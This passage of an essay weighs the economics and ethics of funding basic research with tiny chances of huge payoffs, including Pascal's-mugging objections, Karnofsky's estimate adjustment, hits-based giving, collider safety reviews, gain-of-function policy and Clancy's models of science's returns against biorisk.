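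Another way out is to put an upper limit on value. Suppose a funder counts saving *n* lives as

*n* / (1 + *n* / 1,000,000),

which is close to *n* when *n* is small and never exceeds a million. A one in 10 million chance of saving any number of people then counts for less than a tenth of a life, so the nets win. But this funder would also rather save a million people for certain than take a 49% chance of saving eight billion. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that lives matter less as their number grows. Raising the limit makes such choices rarer but lets long shots back in. With a limit of a trillion, a one in a billion chance can again count for hundreds of lives.

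A finance ministry that counts only economic gains already has something like a limit on the size of a benefit. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year. With a 3% discount rate and 1.8% annual growth, all future output is worth about $8,300 trillion today. A discovery that doubled output forever would be worth that much, and a one in a trillion chance of it would be worth about $8,300. The technology in the collider example would have to be worth more than three times the world's future output. The Pascalian argument therefore depends on benefits that a normal economic appraisal leaves out, such as vast numbers of lives in the distant future, counted in full.

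A funder can also give extra weight to the risk of failure. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, a cautious person starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a function of its probability, such as the square, instead of the probability itself. With the square, a 1% chance of $1 billion is weighted at 0.01% and counts as $100,000, compared with an expected value of $10 million. If the grant costs $1 million, the cautious funder turns it down.

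This doesn't stop the Pascalian argument, because a prize above $10 billion would reverse the decision. To rule out every long shot, the function must treat some small probabilities as zero, which brings back the threshold. In the example, a cautious funder also rejects a grant that most people would consider a good bet, at least as one of many.

### Long shots that cancel out

A small chance of an enormous benefit may be offset by an equally small chance of an enormous harm, or of an enormous benefit from choosing the alternative. Critics of Pascal have long objected that some other god might punish people for wagering on his. Hájek and Jackson report a similar reply to the mugger, that for every mugger who promises a reward for handing over the wallet, there might be another who would give the same reward for keeping it. Likewise, research on positronium might lead to endless suffering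 instead of endless happiness, or the money for the bed nets might save a child who grows up to make a greater discovery.

If the chances match exactly, the long shots cancel out and the donor can decide on ordinary grounds. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* replies that it would be "suspiciously convenient" if they always did. When the stakes are vast, a very small mismatch is enough to outweigh the ordinary grounds. Suppose the research has a chance of 1.1 in 10^15 of creating 10^20 happy lives and a chance of 1.0 in 10^15 of creating as many miserable ones. The difference is worth 10,000 happy lives in expectation, which easily outweighs one death from malaria. If the two chances are swapped, the research has an expected loss of the same size.

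Franklin answers that a possibility, such as an invented god or a mugger's magic, should get no weight until somebody offers at least a half-decent argument for it. Nuclear safety managers consider the risks they have evidence for, and don't refuse to act because they can imagine endless others. Courts similarly convict a defendant despite a fanciful story in which he is innocent.

Sensible funders behave this way, but it is hard to say which possibilities have enough support. This is especially hard in basic science, because nobody can give a reason to expect a particular unforeseen use. Before PCR existed, nobody had reason to expect that a bacterium from a hot spring would make it cheaper. But it was reasonable to think that some discoveries in microbiology would become useful, since earlier ones had. The support for an unlikely benefit can come from the record of similar projects, and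 a funder should ask how good that record is.

### Odds that nobody can check

Suppose a funder has followed 3,000 similar projects and none has produced a great benefit. This is good evidence that each project's chance of success is below about one in 1,000, since a higher chance would probably have produced at least one success. But the record can't show whether the chance is one in 10,000 or one in a billion, and the expected value is 100,000 times larger in the first case.

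Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that evidence is usually too coarse to settle such small probabilities, and that this sometimes justifies treating them as zero. Unlike Monton's, this reason concerns what the funder knows rather than how much risk it should accept. It also explains some of our reactions better. Hájek and Jackson discuss a warlord who will release a medicine that could save millions of people if you give her your wallet and it snows in Los Angeles next week. Paying her seems more reasonable than paying the mugger, although snow there is extremely unlikely. One difference is that weather records give us some evidence about the chance of snow, while we have no records of muggers with magic powers.

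The evidence gives the funder no reason to prefer this long shot to the many others that someone could propose. Treating its chance of success as zero is convenient but less accurate, because the funder doesn't know that the chance is zero, and thousands of neglected chances could add up to something important.

Choosing among proposals makes the problem worse. Suppose 100 projects are each worth $10 million, and the estimates of their value are right on average but typically miss by $5 million in either direction. A funder that picks the project with the highest estimate will expect about $22 million and get $10 million, because the highest estimate is usually an overestimate. Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that this disappointment occurs even when every estimate is unbiased. If the typical error is $50 million, the highest estimate will be about $135 million.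 Rough guesses have larger errors than careful estimates, so they tend to rise to the top of a ranking that includes both.

Leaving out the numbers doesn't avoid the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) observes that informal comparisons between charities also involve uncertainty, possible bias and a search for the best option. A panel that funds whichever proposal sounds most exciting makes the same kind of selection.

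### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a remedy in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He began with the example that a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is probably better than one with three reviews averaging 5. A beer-rating website handled the same problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, each with the site's average score of 3.66. With those added, a beer with three perfect reviews scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

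The average that a funder expects before seeing the estimate, together with how widely it expects results to vary, is its prior. Karnofsky argued that the funder should pull each estimate toward the prior, and pull the rough ones furthest. If the prior and the errors both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the adjusted value is

(*m* / *s*² + *X* / *e*²) / (1 / *s*² + 1 / *e*²),

where *m* is the prior average, *s* is how far projects typically differ from it, *X* is the estimate and *e* is its typical error.

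In Karnofsky's main case, the prior average is 0, *s* is 1, and the estimate is so rough that *e* is as large as *X* itself. The adjusted value is then *X* / (*X*² + 1), so a claimed value of 10 becomes about 0.1, and a claimed value of 100 becomes about 0.01. The mugger therefore makes his offer less attractive by promising more. Karnofsky criticised people who instead assume a 99.99% chance that such a claim is worthless. Even this seemingly cautious assumption leaves an expected value of 0.0001 × *X*, so a large enough *X* would still justify accepting the offer.

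Here is how the method might work for two research projects. Project A has an estimated return of $10 per dollar, with a typical error of $2. Project B has an estimated return of $50 per dollar, with a typical error of $50. Past projects returned $2 per dollar on average. The adjusted returns depend on how much those past projects varied:

| Typical variation among past projects | Project A, adjusted | Project B, adjusted |
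|---|---|---|
| $2 | $6.0 | $2.1 |
| $20 | $9.9 | $8.6 |
| $50 | $10.0 | $26.0 |

The funder should choose A if past returns were all fairly similar, even though the estimate for B is five times higher, and B if they varied a great deal. Karnofsky admitted that the choice of prior is debatable and that funders often can't say which past projects to compare a new one with. He preferred to rely partly on judgement and to trust conclusions that several unrelated lines of evidence support.

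The philosopher Toby Ord agreed in a comment that funders should adjust estimates, but denied that the normal distribution suits cases like the mugger's. This matters for research because a normal distribution with an average of $2 and a typical variation of $2 makes a return of $100 per dollar practically impossible, even though a few discoveries have probably returned far more. A better prior for research might be that one project in 1,000 produces $10 billion and the rest produce nothing. With this prior, a weak signal is well worth following. If reviewers are ten times as likely to be enthusiastic about a future success as about a future failure, their enthusiasm raises the chance of success from 0.1% to about 1%, and the expected benefit from $10 million to about $99 million.

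So the adjustment rules out only those long shots whose huge benefit comes solely from the estimate, with nothing in the record to suggest that such benefits occur. Ord also objected that Karnofsky had criticised a careless way of calculating expected value, not the aim of maximising it. That seems right, so a fanatic could accept the adjustment too.

### How many bets a funder can make

People often defend maximizing expected value by saying that gains and losses even out over many decisions. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that all but the most risk-averse people would want to do it consistently if they considered their choices as a series. The series must be longer when success is less likely. If each grant independently has a probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* grants is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which reaches 95% when *n* is about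 3 / *p*.

Compare two kinds of grant that each cost $1 million and have the same expected benefit:

| | 1 in 100 chance of $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 chance of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit of a grant | $10 million | $10 million |
| Grants needed for a 95% chance of a success | about 300 | about 300,000 |
| Cost of those grants | $0.3 billion | $300 billion |
| Chance of a success from 300 grants | 95% | 0.3% |

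A large foundation can afford 300 grants of the first kind and will probably see at least one succeed, whereas 300 of the second kind will almost certainly all fail. The cautious funder who squares probabilities rejected a single grant with a 1% chance of $1 billion, but would accept 300 of them, because that rule values them together at about $2 billion and they cost $0.3 billion. The same rule values 300 grants of the second kind at only $9 million. A funder can therefore often set aside the dispute about risk by judging the programme as a whole, provided the grants have moderate odds.

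A large programme also helps a funder check its estimate of the chance of success. If each grant has a 1% chance, a run of 300 failures should happen only about 5% of the time, so such a run gives the funder good reason to doubt its estimate. If the estimated chance is 1 in 100,000, it would take 300,000 failures to raise as much doubt, and the funder could support worthless research for generations without finding out.

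A government can fund more grants than a foundation can. At $1 million each, 300,000 grants would cost $300 billion, which is what the United States spends on all basic research in a little over two years. If that whole budget went to grants with a one in 100,000 chance of a $1 trillion benefit, the country could expect a success most years. If only 1% of it did, making 300,000 grants would take more than 200 years. No one could make enough bets to expect a win at odds as long as the mugger's. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* gives the example of a person who takes a bet with odds of one in 10^21 every second for 60 years, or about 1.9 billion bets. The chance of losing all of them is 99.9999999998%.

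The calculation assumes that the grants are independent, but often they aren't. Suppose all 300 depend on the same theory, which has a 50% chance of being wrong. If it is right, each grant has a 2% chance of success, and if it is wrong, none can succeed. Each grant still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success is now just under 50%, and adding more grants that depend on the theory cannot raise it above 50%. A funder that wants a large programme to protect it against total failure has to back competing ideas.

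### Hits-based giving

Five years after his warning about rough estimates, Karnofsky defended a policy that seems to conflict with it. He wrote in *Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky 2016) that Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, would support work with more than a 90% chance of failure if the expected value was high enough. For example, he considered two $1 million grants equally good if one was certain to prevent 500 early deaths and the other had a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. At a 2017 event, he compared the policy to venture capital, where nine investments out of ten may fail and the tenth can pay for them all.

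These odds are much better than the mugger's. If each grant has an independent 10% chance of success, ten grants all fail about 35% of the time, and 29 grants are enough for a 95% chance of at least one success. Hits-based giving, as Karnofsky describes it, is therefore a policy for moderate risks rather than a form of fanaticism, although his description sets no lower limit on the odds.

Karnofsky's evidence came partly from the history of philanthropy. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving over a billion people from starvation. The feminist and philanthropist Katharine McCormick was, by one account, the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky acknowledged that this list might leave out many failures, but thought the successes were large enough to make up for them.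 *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed checking how many of Open Philanthropy's own grants had succeeded, which a funder would need to know to test the policy.

Both of these successes came from use-inspired research. The agricultural scientists wanted larger harvests, and McCormick wanted a contraceptive. These successes support taking risks on research with a clear practical goal, but they provide much less evidence about research with no use in view.

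The policy also gives up some of the usual protections against error. Karnofsky wrote that a funder looking for hits should not insist on strong evidence, follow expert consensus or expect to justify every decision fully in writing, because the best opportunities may look bad to most people. Bad opportunities also look bad, and he proposed to tell the two apart through deep knowledge of a field and by considering the best and worst plausible results. This fits his earlier argument only if that knowledge makes the estimates considerably more accurate. Otherwise the funder is choosing from the top of a list of rough guesses, which he had warned against.

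### Which basic research is which kind of bet

Much small-scale basic research resembles the grants with a 1 in 100 chance. Projects are fairly cheap, funders support thousands of them, and they have some record of what happened to earlier ones. Studies that followed NIH grants and promising biomedical findings forward suggest that practical success is uncommon but not astronomically unlikely, though they don't give the chance of a billion-dollar benefit. A funder of biology or chemistry can rely on expected value for such projects if it supports a variety of them and follows the results for long enough.

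Research in a field that has rarely or never had a practical payoff is closer to the grants with a 1 in 100,000 chance, or to something even less likely, and the funder can't tell which. A government might reasonably spend a small part of its budget on such work in case it proves useful, but it can't claim to know that the expected payoff is ten times the cost. A better reason would have to come from the value of the knowledge itself.

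A giant collider fits neither pattern well, because the funder can make only one such bet. Three hundred colliders at 20 billion francs each would cost 6 trillion. If a single machine had a 1% chance of producing a major technology, that technology would have to be worth 2 trillion francs for the machine to break even on it alone. It is also unclear which past discoveries to use in estimating the odds. Physicists can point to electromagnetism and quantum theory, which had enormous practical results. A critic can reply that those theories describe matter under conditions that engineers can reproduce cheaply, while the Higgs boson exists only for an instant in very expensive machines. The choice of discoveries could change the estimated odds by a factor of thousands, and there is no obvious way to make that choice. A government should therefore decide on a collider by its more predictable benefits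 and by what its citizens would pay for the knowledge, without putting a figure on a technology that nobody can describe.

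## Counting the costs, including small chances of disaster

A country gives up more for a project than the money it spends. The money and the scientists could have gone to other work, and raising the money through taxes does some harm. A few kinds of research also carry a small chance of killing a great many people, a risk that budgets don't include. Advocates of basic science often leave out these losses and risks, some of which are large enough to change a decision.

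### What else the money and the scientists could do

Suppose a research council has $100 million to spend and three proposals to choose from:

| Proposal | Cost ($ million) | Expected benefit ($ million) | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A telescope | 100 | 150 | $1.50 |
| Battery chemistry | 50 | 120 | $2.40 |
| Soil microbes | 50 | 100 | $2.00 |

The telescope is worth $50 million more than it costs, so it passes a cost-benefit test. But the other two projects together cost the same and bring $220 million in benefits, so a council that funds the telescope instead gets $70 million less. Economists call the value of the best alternative the opportunity cost.

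The best alternative use of the money depends on who is spending it. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, put the cost of saving a life through bed nets and similar aid at a few thousand dollars. At $5,000 a life, the telescope costs as much as saving 20,000 people. A philanthropist who can spend money anywhere has to take that comparison seriously. A science ministry usually can't buy bed nets, so its realistic alternative is other research. If parliament cancels the telescope, the savings may go to a motorway or a tax cut.

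Berger and Oehlsen, who help run Coefficient Giving, accept very high estimates of the average return on research. Even so, they say only that the best individual projects, and efforts to improve research funding as a whole, do enough good per dollar for their organisation to support. Matt Clancy, who leads its economic growth fund, used made-up numbers to explain the appeal of such efforts in an interview with 80,000 Hours. If $1 billion a year could make $360 billion of science 10% more productive, that would be like getting another $36 billion of science for $1 billion. Nobody knows whether $1 billion would buy so large an improvement, but anyone asking for a bigger research budget should at least consider whether the present budget could produce more.

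A project's accounts may also understate the cost of its scientists by counting only their salaries. If a physicist would otherwise have done industrial research that returned $5 to society for every dollar spent, hiring her costs society much more than her salary. An advocate who cites high social returns on research therefore has to accept that moving scientists from one kind of research to another is expensive.

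More money doesn't immediately produce more scientists, either. The economist Austan Goolsbee argued in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that much of any increase in American research spending goes into higher pay for people already doing research. He thought that studies that ignore this may overstate the spending's effect by 30% to 50%. The problem should shrink as higher pay attracts more students, and Fieldhouse and Mertens found more researchers about three years after a budget increase. It is probably worst when a small field suddenly gets a lot of money.

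### The economic loss from taxes

Suppose an employer would pay $100 for an extra shift and a nurse would work it for $80. A 30% tax would leave her with $70, so she stays at home. Together, the nurse and the employer lose the $20 gain from the shift, and the government collects no tax on it. Losses like this are a cost of taxation in addition to the money taxpayers hand over.

Estimates of the loss from raising taxes vary widely. In 1992, the White House budget office told analysts to add 25 cents to every dollar of cost when testing some public investments. Martin Feldstein, a Harvard economist, later put the loss from a general rise in American income tax rates at nearly $2 per extra dollar of revenue, though most estimates are lower.

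Adding even 25% to the Large Hadron Collider's cost would raise it from €13.5 billion to €16.9 billion, which is more than the collider's estimated benefits of €16.4 billion. The planned Future Circular Collider has the same ratio of benefits to costs, so its costs would also exceed its benefits.

Research that raises incomes also raises tax revenue. Fieldhouse and Mertens's preferred estimate implies that a dollar of non-defence research adds output worth about $7.40 today. American federal taxes take roughly 17% of output, so the government would eventually get back about $1.26 and could cut other taxes. The estimate is an average over many fields, and the government has to wait years for the money. But if the estimate is roughly right, the cost of taxation is a weak objection to research with large practical payoffs. The objection is much stronger for a telescope, because the government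 can't tax the pleasure people get from knowing how galaxies form.

### Whether a collider could destroy the Earth

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine that smashes gold nuclei together. Newspapers asked whether it might destroy the planet, and the laboratory asked four physicists to find out. They considered three possibilities. The collisions might create a black hole, or push empty space into a more stable state that would spread at nearly the speed of light. They might also create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could turn everything it touched into more of itself.

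The reviewers, Wit Busza and three colleagues, concluded that established theory ruled out all three. They also had evidence that did not depend on the theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Moon at comparable energies for billions of years without destroying it. Three physicists at CERN made a similar argument about stars. If such collisions produced dangerous strangelets in space, some would have fallen into stars and made them explode, and astronomers would see more explosions than they do. From this they calculated that the chance that RHIC would cause a disaster was below one in 50 million.

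In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent objected to treating that figure as reassuring. With six billion people alive, a one in 50 million chance of killing everyone means 120 expected deaths. The most cautious limit in the Brookhaven review allowed up to 60,000 expected deaths. No government would approve an experiment it expected to kill 120 bystanders. Kent calculated that to match the usual standards for radiation, the risk would have to be below one in 10^15 a year, and much lower if future generations count.

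These figures were upper limits, not estimates, so a limit of one in 50 million is compatible with a true risk of zero. Kent acknowledged that the Brookhaven reviewers relied mainly on theory. His criticism applies to people who said the limits alone were reassuring. He wanted governments to agree on an acceptable risk before anyone designed the experiment, and to include experts with no stake in the result.

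Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, included the disaster in a cost-benefit analysis in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He valued the loss of the human race at $600 trillion, which he considered conservative, and supposed that RHIC had a one in 10 million chance of causing it each year. That makes the expected cost $60 million a year, a substantial addition to the cost of running the machine. But if the chance is one in a trillion, the expected cost is only $600 a year. Posner was right to count the disaster as a cost, but his $60 million figure depends on a probability that he had to assume.

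A 2008 CERN safety review reported that cosmic rays had already produced as many comparable collisions on Earth as about 100,000 Large Hadron Collider research programmes would, without destroying the planet. The comparison is incomplete because anything a cosmic ray creates is moving fast and may pass straight through the Earth, while a black hole made by two beams meeting head-on might be slow enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered this objection by pointing to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast black holes and have survived for billions of years.

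Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg raised a more general problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A safety argument can give a tiny probability of disaster, but the argument itself may contain a mistake. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster, if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster, if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed. Suppose also that, if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in 10 million, a hundred times the risk in the report. Since almost all the danger comes from that possibility, a more precise calculation within the same argument would hardly help.

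Experts do make such mistakes. In 1954, American weapons scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. Retractions of scientific papers also suggest that well over one argument in a billion is wrong.

The weak point of the formula is that it needs a separate estimate of the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. A flawed proof that something is safe doesn't make it dangerous, and even with no safety argument at all, physicists would have little reason to expect a new collider to end the world. Independent arguments also help, because they are less likely to all be flawed. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both fail is one in a million.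 The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider uses separate arguments based on theory and on several kinds of star, but these share some physics, so their flaws may be related.

The possibility of disaster is a good reason for an independent review, but probably not for rejecting the next collider. Even the proton machine that might later be built in the Future Circular Collider's tunnel would produce less energetic collisions than the strongest cosmic rays do.

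### Risky research on influenza

Colliders have never caused a disaster of this kind, and the mechanism is hypothetical. Research on infectious diseases could cause one by a known mechanism, since laboratory workers sometimes catch what they study. In 2011, two research groups announced that they had altered a bird flu virus so that it spread between mammals. They hoped to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. Critics feared that the altered virus might escape and start one.

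The two sides could not agree even roughly on the risk. In 2014, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the research groups, calculated that with his laboratory's precautions a pandemic would result less than once in 33 billion years. Even Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate implies one about every 10,000 years, which is more than three million times as often. The point Ord and his colleagues made about colliders applies with more force here, because the chance that Fouchier overlooked something is surely much higher than one in 33 billion.

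The American government paused its funding of the most worrying experiments in October 2014 and commissioned a risk-benefit assessment from the consulting company Gryphon Scientific. In the assessment, delivered in 2015 and 2016, the company estimated that laboratory accidents with the worst influenza strains would cause a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years.

Suppose such a pandemic would kill 10 million people. If one happened every 13,000 years, it would cause about 770 expected deaths a year. If one happened every 560 years, it would cause about 18,000. Research that saved 5,000 lives a year would be worth doing at the lower risk but not at the higher one. This wide range would matter less if the benefits clearly fell outside it. But the assessment described the benefits, such as better vaccines and earlier warnings, mostly in words, so nobody could subtract the expected deaths from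 the lives saved.

The two sides also disagreed about what to compare the dangerous experiments with. Lipsitch had argued that safer experiments could provide much of the same knowledge. If so, the dangerous experiments should be credited only with the benefit they add to the safer ones, which may be small. Defenders of the dangerous experiments thought that only a direct test could show which changes make a virus spread.

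The assessment was still useful for identifying sources of danger, since it compared many kinds of experiment and accident. *Dangerous Science*, a 2020 book that examines the influenza dispute, recommends using risk-benefit assessment this way, to help scientists design safer experiments. A government deciding whether to allow the experiments needs more than such an assessment. An advisory board concluded in 2016 that a small subset of the experiments needed extra oversight, and the government lifted its pause in 2017. Berger and Oehlsen think this was plausibly a case of too little attention to safety.

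The United States has since turned from case-by-case review to prohibition. On 20 July 2026, the White House approved a policy that replaces the rules of 2024, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). In the National Institutes of Health's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit ban on "dangerous gain-of-function research". Gain-of-function research changes a pathogen so that, for example, it spreads more easily or causes worse disease. The ban covers federal funding and was due to take effect in mid-November.

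The policy lists seven categories of research that the government will not fund, without attempting the calculation that the assessment could not complete. It states that in some clear cases the "potential benefits of life sciences research do not outweigh the potential risks", as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports. A new federal board will review proposals that might fall into these categories. A ban makes sense when the possible harm is vast, the benefit is modest and nobody can agree on the odds. But it shifts the argument to which experiments the categories cover. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear that the vague wording will make the rules harder to follow. Lipsitch, one of the strongest advocates of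 regulation, told reporters that the policy could prove too lax or too strict.

Banning research also means losing its benefits. The American Society for Microbiology says this ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. The government had already paused 40 projects in 2025, and about half of them reportedly concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. If those projects were never likely to start a pandemic, pausing them harms patients without making anyone much safer.

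### Whether a faster pace of science is good

No one can ban a dangerous discovery without foreseeing it. In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques are so closely linked that it is impossible to stop the harmful ones without also stopping the useful ones. If he was right, a funder of basic biology has to ask whether biology as a whole does more good than harm. Clancy (2024) tries to quantify this in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*.

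Clancy imagines a parent whose child will be born just as science advances enough for small groups to make new and deadly viruses. From then on, everyone will face an added chance *d* each year of dying from one. He calls this period the time of perils. The parent can't prevent it, but can delay it by a year by stopping science for a year.

Letting science continue means that the child spends one more year in danger. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the expected loss is 2*d* lifetimes. The gain goes to the grandchild, who will be slightly richer and live slightly longer:

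- Clancy assumes that a year of science raises later incomes by 0.25%. He measures welfare on a scale where a year of healthy life is worth 2 and a 1% rise in income is worth about 0.01. The gain is therefore 0.0025 / 2, or 0.125% of the grandchild's lifetime welfare.
- Life expectancy worldwide was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by 0.338 years a year. Clancy credits science with 56% of the rise, or 0.19 years, which is 0.261% of a lifetime.

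The parent should be indifferent when the loss equals the gain:

2*d* = 0.125% + 0.261%, so *d* ≈ 0.2%.

Science should continue if the new dangers add less than 0.2 percentage points to everyone's annual risk of death. This threshold is high. Covid-19 killed about 10 million people in 2021, roughly 0.13% of the world's population, and the new dangers would have to kill a larger share than that every year to reach it.

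The threshold rises if the parent also cares about great-grandchildren. Three lives are then at risk and two benefit, and the break-even risk is about 0.26%. This holds only if the gains last. If later generations would have caught up anyway, including them weakens the case for science.

Clancy's fuller models add up the welfare of everyone alive now or later. Clancy assumes that the danger begins in about 15 years, but that research takes 74 years to benefit the average person, about 20 for a discovery to become a technology and another 54 for it to spread around the world. Both models also include a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends are no longer a guide. In the simpler model, a pause in science permanently slows population growth. In the other, births are fixed, so research affects only how long people live, and medical gains shrink over time. Science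 breaks even at an added risk of 0.1545% in the simpler model and 0.1315% in the other, not far from the parent's 0.2%.

The forecasts come from a tournament in 2022 on threats to human survival. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on other subjects. They estimated the chances of engineered pandemics of various sizes by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and Clancy worked out what those estimates imply about the yearly risk of death:

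| Forecast | Added yearly risk of death | Return in the simpler model | Return with shrinking medical gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new danger | 0 | 331 | 69 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 326 | 68 |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.0385% | 239 | 48 |

A return of 69 means that a dollar spent on science does 69 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

In a population of eight billion, the superforecasters' figure means about 170,000 extra deaths a year and the experts' figure about three million. The lower break-even point is about 10.5 million deaths a year. So even on the experts' forecast, science does much more good than harm, although the extra deaths offset almost a third of the benefit. The experts' risk would have to more than triple to reverse this result. But the result is less certain than it looks in the table, because only 14 of the experts specialised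 in biosecurity and Clancy had to make several assumptions to get yearly risks from their answers.

### Adding the chance of extinction

In these models, a pandemic kills some number of people, but humanity survives. A pandemic that killed everyone would also prevent all later generations from existing. To include this possibility, Clancy subtracts the yearly chance of extinction multiplied by the value of the future lost.

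His figures imply that, with shrinking medical gains and the superforecasters' risk, the ordinary effects of a year of science are worth about 0.03 of a year of the whole world's present welfare, or 11 days of it. The superforecasters' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk of 0.00016% during the time of perils, or one in 625,000. Science then breaks even if the future is worth

0.03 / 0.0000016 ≈ 19,000 years

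of present welfare. The experts' forecasts imply a risk of 0.02286%, about one in 4,400, which is 143 times higher. On that figure, science breaks even if the future is worth only 95 years. The simpler model gives about 91,000 years and 472 years.

The economist Tyler Cowen has said that he expects humanity to last for centuries, but not for 50,000 years. If he is right and people in the future are about as well off as today, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk would probably not justify slowing science, but the experts' estimate might. The disagreement between the two groups barely affected the calculation for deaths, because both forecasts were far below the break-even point. For extinction, reasonable estimates of the value of the future fall between the two break-even points, so whether slowing science is justified can depend on which group's forecast is used.

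The answer also depends on how much we discount future welfare. Clancy calculates that, on the experts' figures, anyone who discounts it by less than about 1.4% a year should prefer to pause science. On the superforecasters' figures, the rate would have to be below about 0.05% to favor a pause. Many philosophers think the only good reason to discount future welfare is that people may not exist to enjoy it, which could justify a rate between these two.

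Clancy prefers the superforecasters' estimates for three reasons. First, participants who were best at predicting what others would say gave lower estimates of extinction from all causes. Among the experts, the fifth who predicted best put the risk at 1.1% by 2100, and the fifth who predicted worst put it at 32%. Second, people who worried more about artificial intelligence also gave much higher odds of a catastrophe from asteroids and volcanoes. This suggests general pessimism, and pessimists may be more likely to become experts on catastrophe. Third, specialists estimated in 2014 how many biological attacks various groups would carry out between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates added up to 2.75, but there was apparently only one attack.

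The asteroid result is the most persuasive of these, though it could also mean that the superforecasters were too optimistic. Predicting other people's opinions is different from predicting pandemics, and the difference between one attack and 2.75 could easily be due to chance.

Clancy gives the superforecasters a 75% chance of being right. If the experts are right instead, he sees a 50% chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, in which case slowing science would not delay them. He also sees a 50% chance that faster science would reduce the risk by producing defences sooner. That leaves about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk.

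Clancy does not multiply this 6% by the size of the loss, because he distrusts models so far from experience. But expected-value calculations are meant to handle small probabilities of very large losses. A 6% chance that the experts' estimate of extinction risk is right is equivalent to a risk of about 0.0014% a year, nine times the superforecasters' figure. At that risk, the break-even value of the future falls from 19,000 years to about 2,000. The cases in which faster science makes people safer would offset some of this, though nobody knows how much. If we use Clancy's own odds, the case for faster science depends heavily on how long civilisation is likely to last.

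### Newer forecasts and a reply from Clancy's employer

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, has since checked 38 of its shorter-term questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on questions that had an answer by mid-2025. Neither group foresaw how fast artificial intelligence would improve. Similar accuracy on ordinary questions doesn't show who is right about extinction, but it weakens the argument for trusting superforecasters more because of their record.

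In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people is. The median expert put the yearly chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a model had already done so by April 2025. Experts and forecasters gave similar answers about epidemics, though they disagreed more about extinction.

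These are chances of an epidemic, not of any one person's death, so Clancy's model can't use them directly. At 1.5% a year, the average epidemic would have to kill about 700 million people to reach his lower break-even point. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates a smaller toll, concluding that AI could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. That danger is serious, but it hardly justifies giving up a year of medical progress. Neither study settles the question of extinction.

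Both studies also attribute the extra danger to AI helping people use biology, which partly supports Clancy's suggestion that it may be too late for a pause in basic research to help. Other measures may work better. In one scenario, Williams and colleagues' median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% without new safeguards, and at 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from getting around their models' restrictions and sellers of synthetic genetic material had to screen customers and orders.

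Berger and Oehlsen are less reassured than Clancy. They report that their organisation's biosecurity team thinks the tournament's forecasts "badly underestimate" the risk in the coming decades, and they find that view unusually plausible. They also see no principled reason to leave out extreme risks just because they are hard to forecast. They respond by continuing to support faster science and devoting about 20% of that programme to work that should also make biology safer. They believe this is enough for the programme as a whole to reduce the danger.

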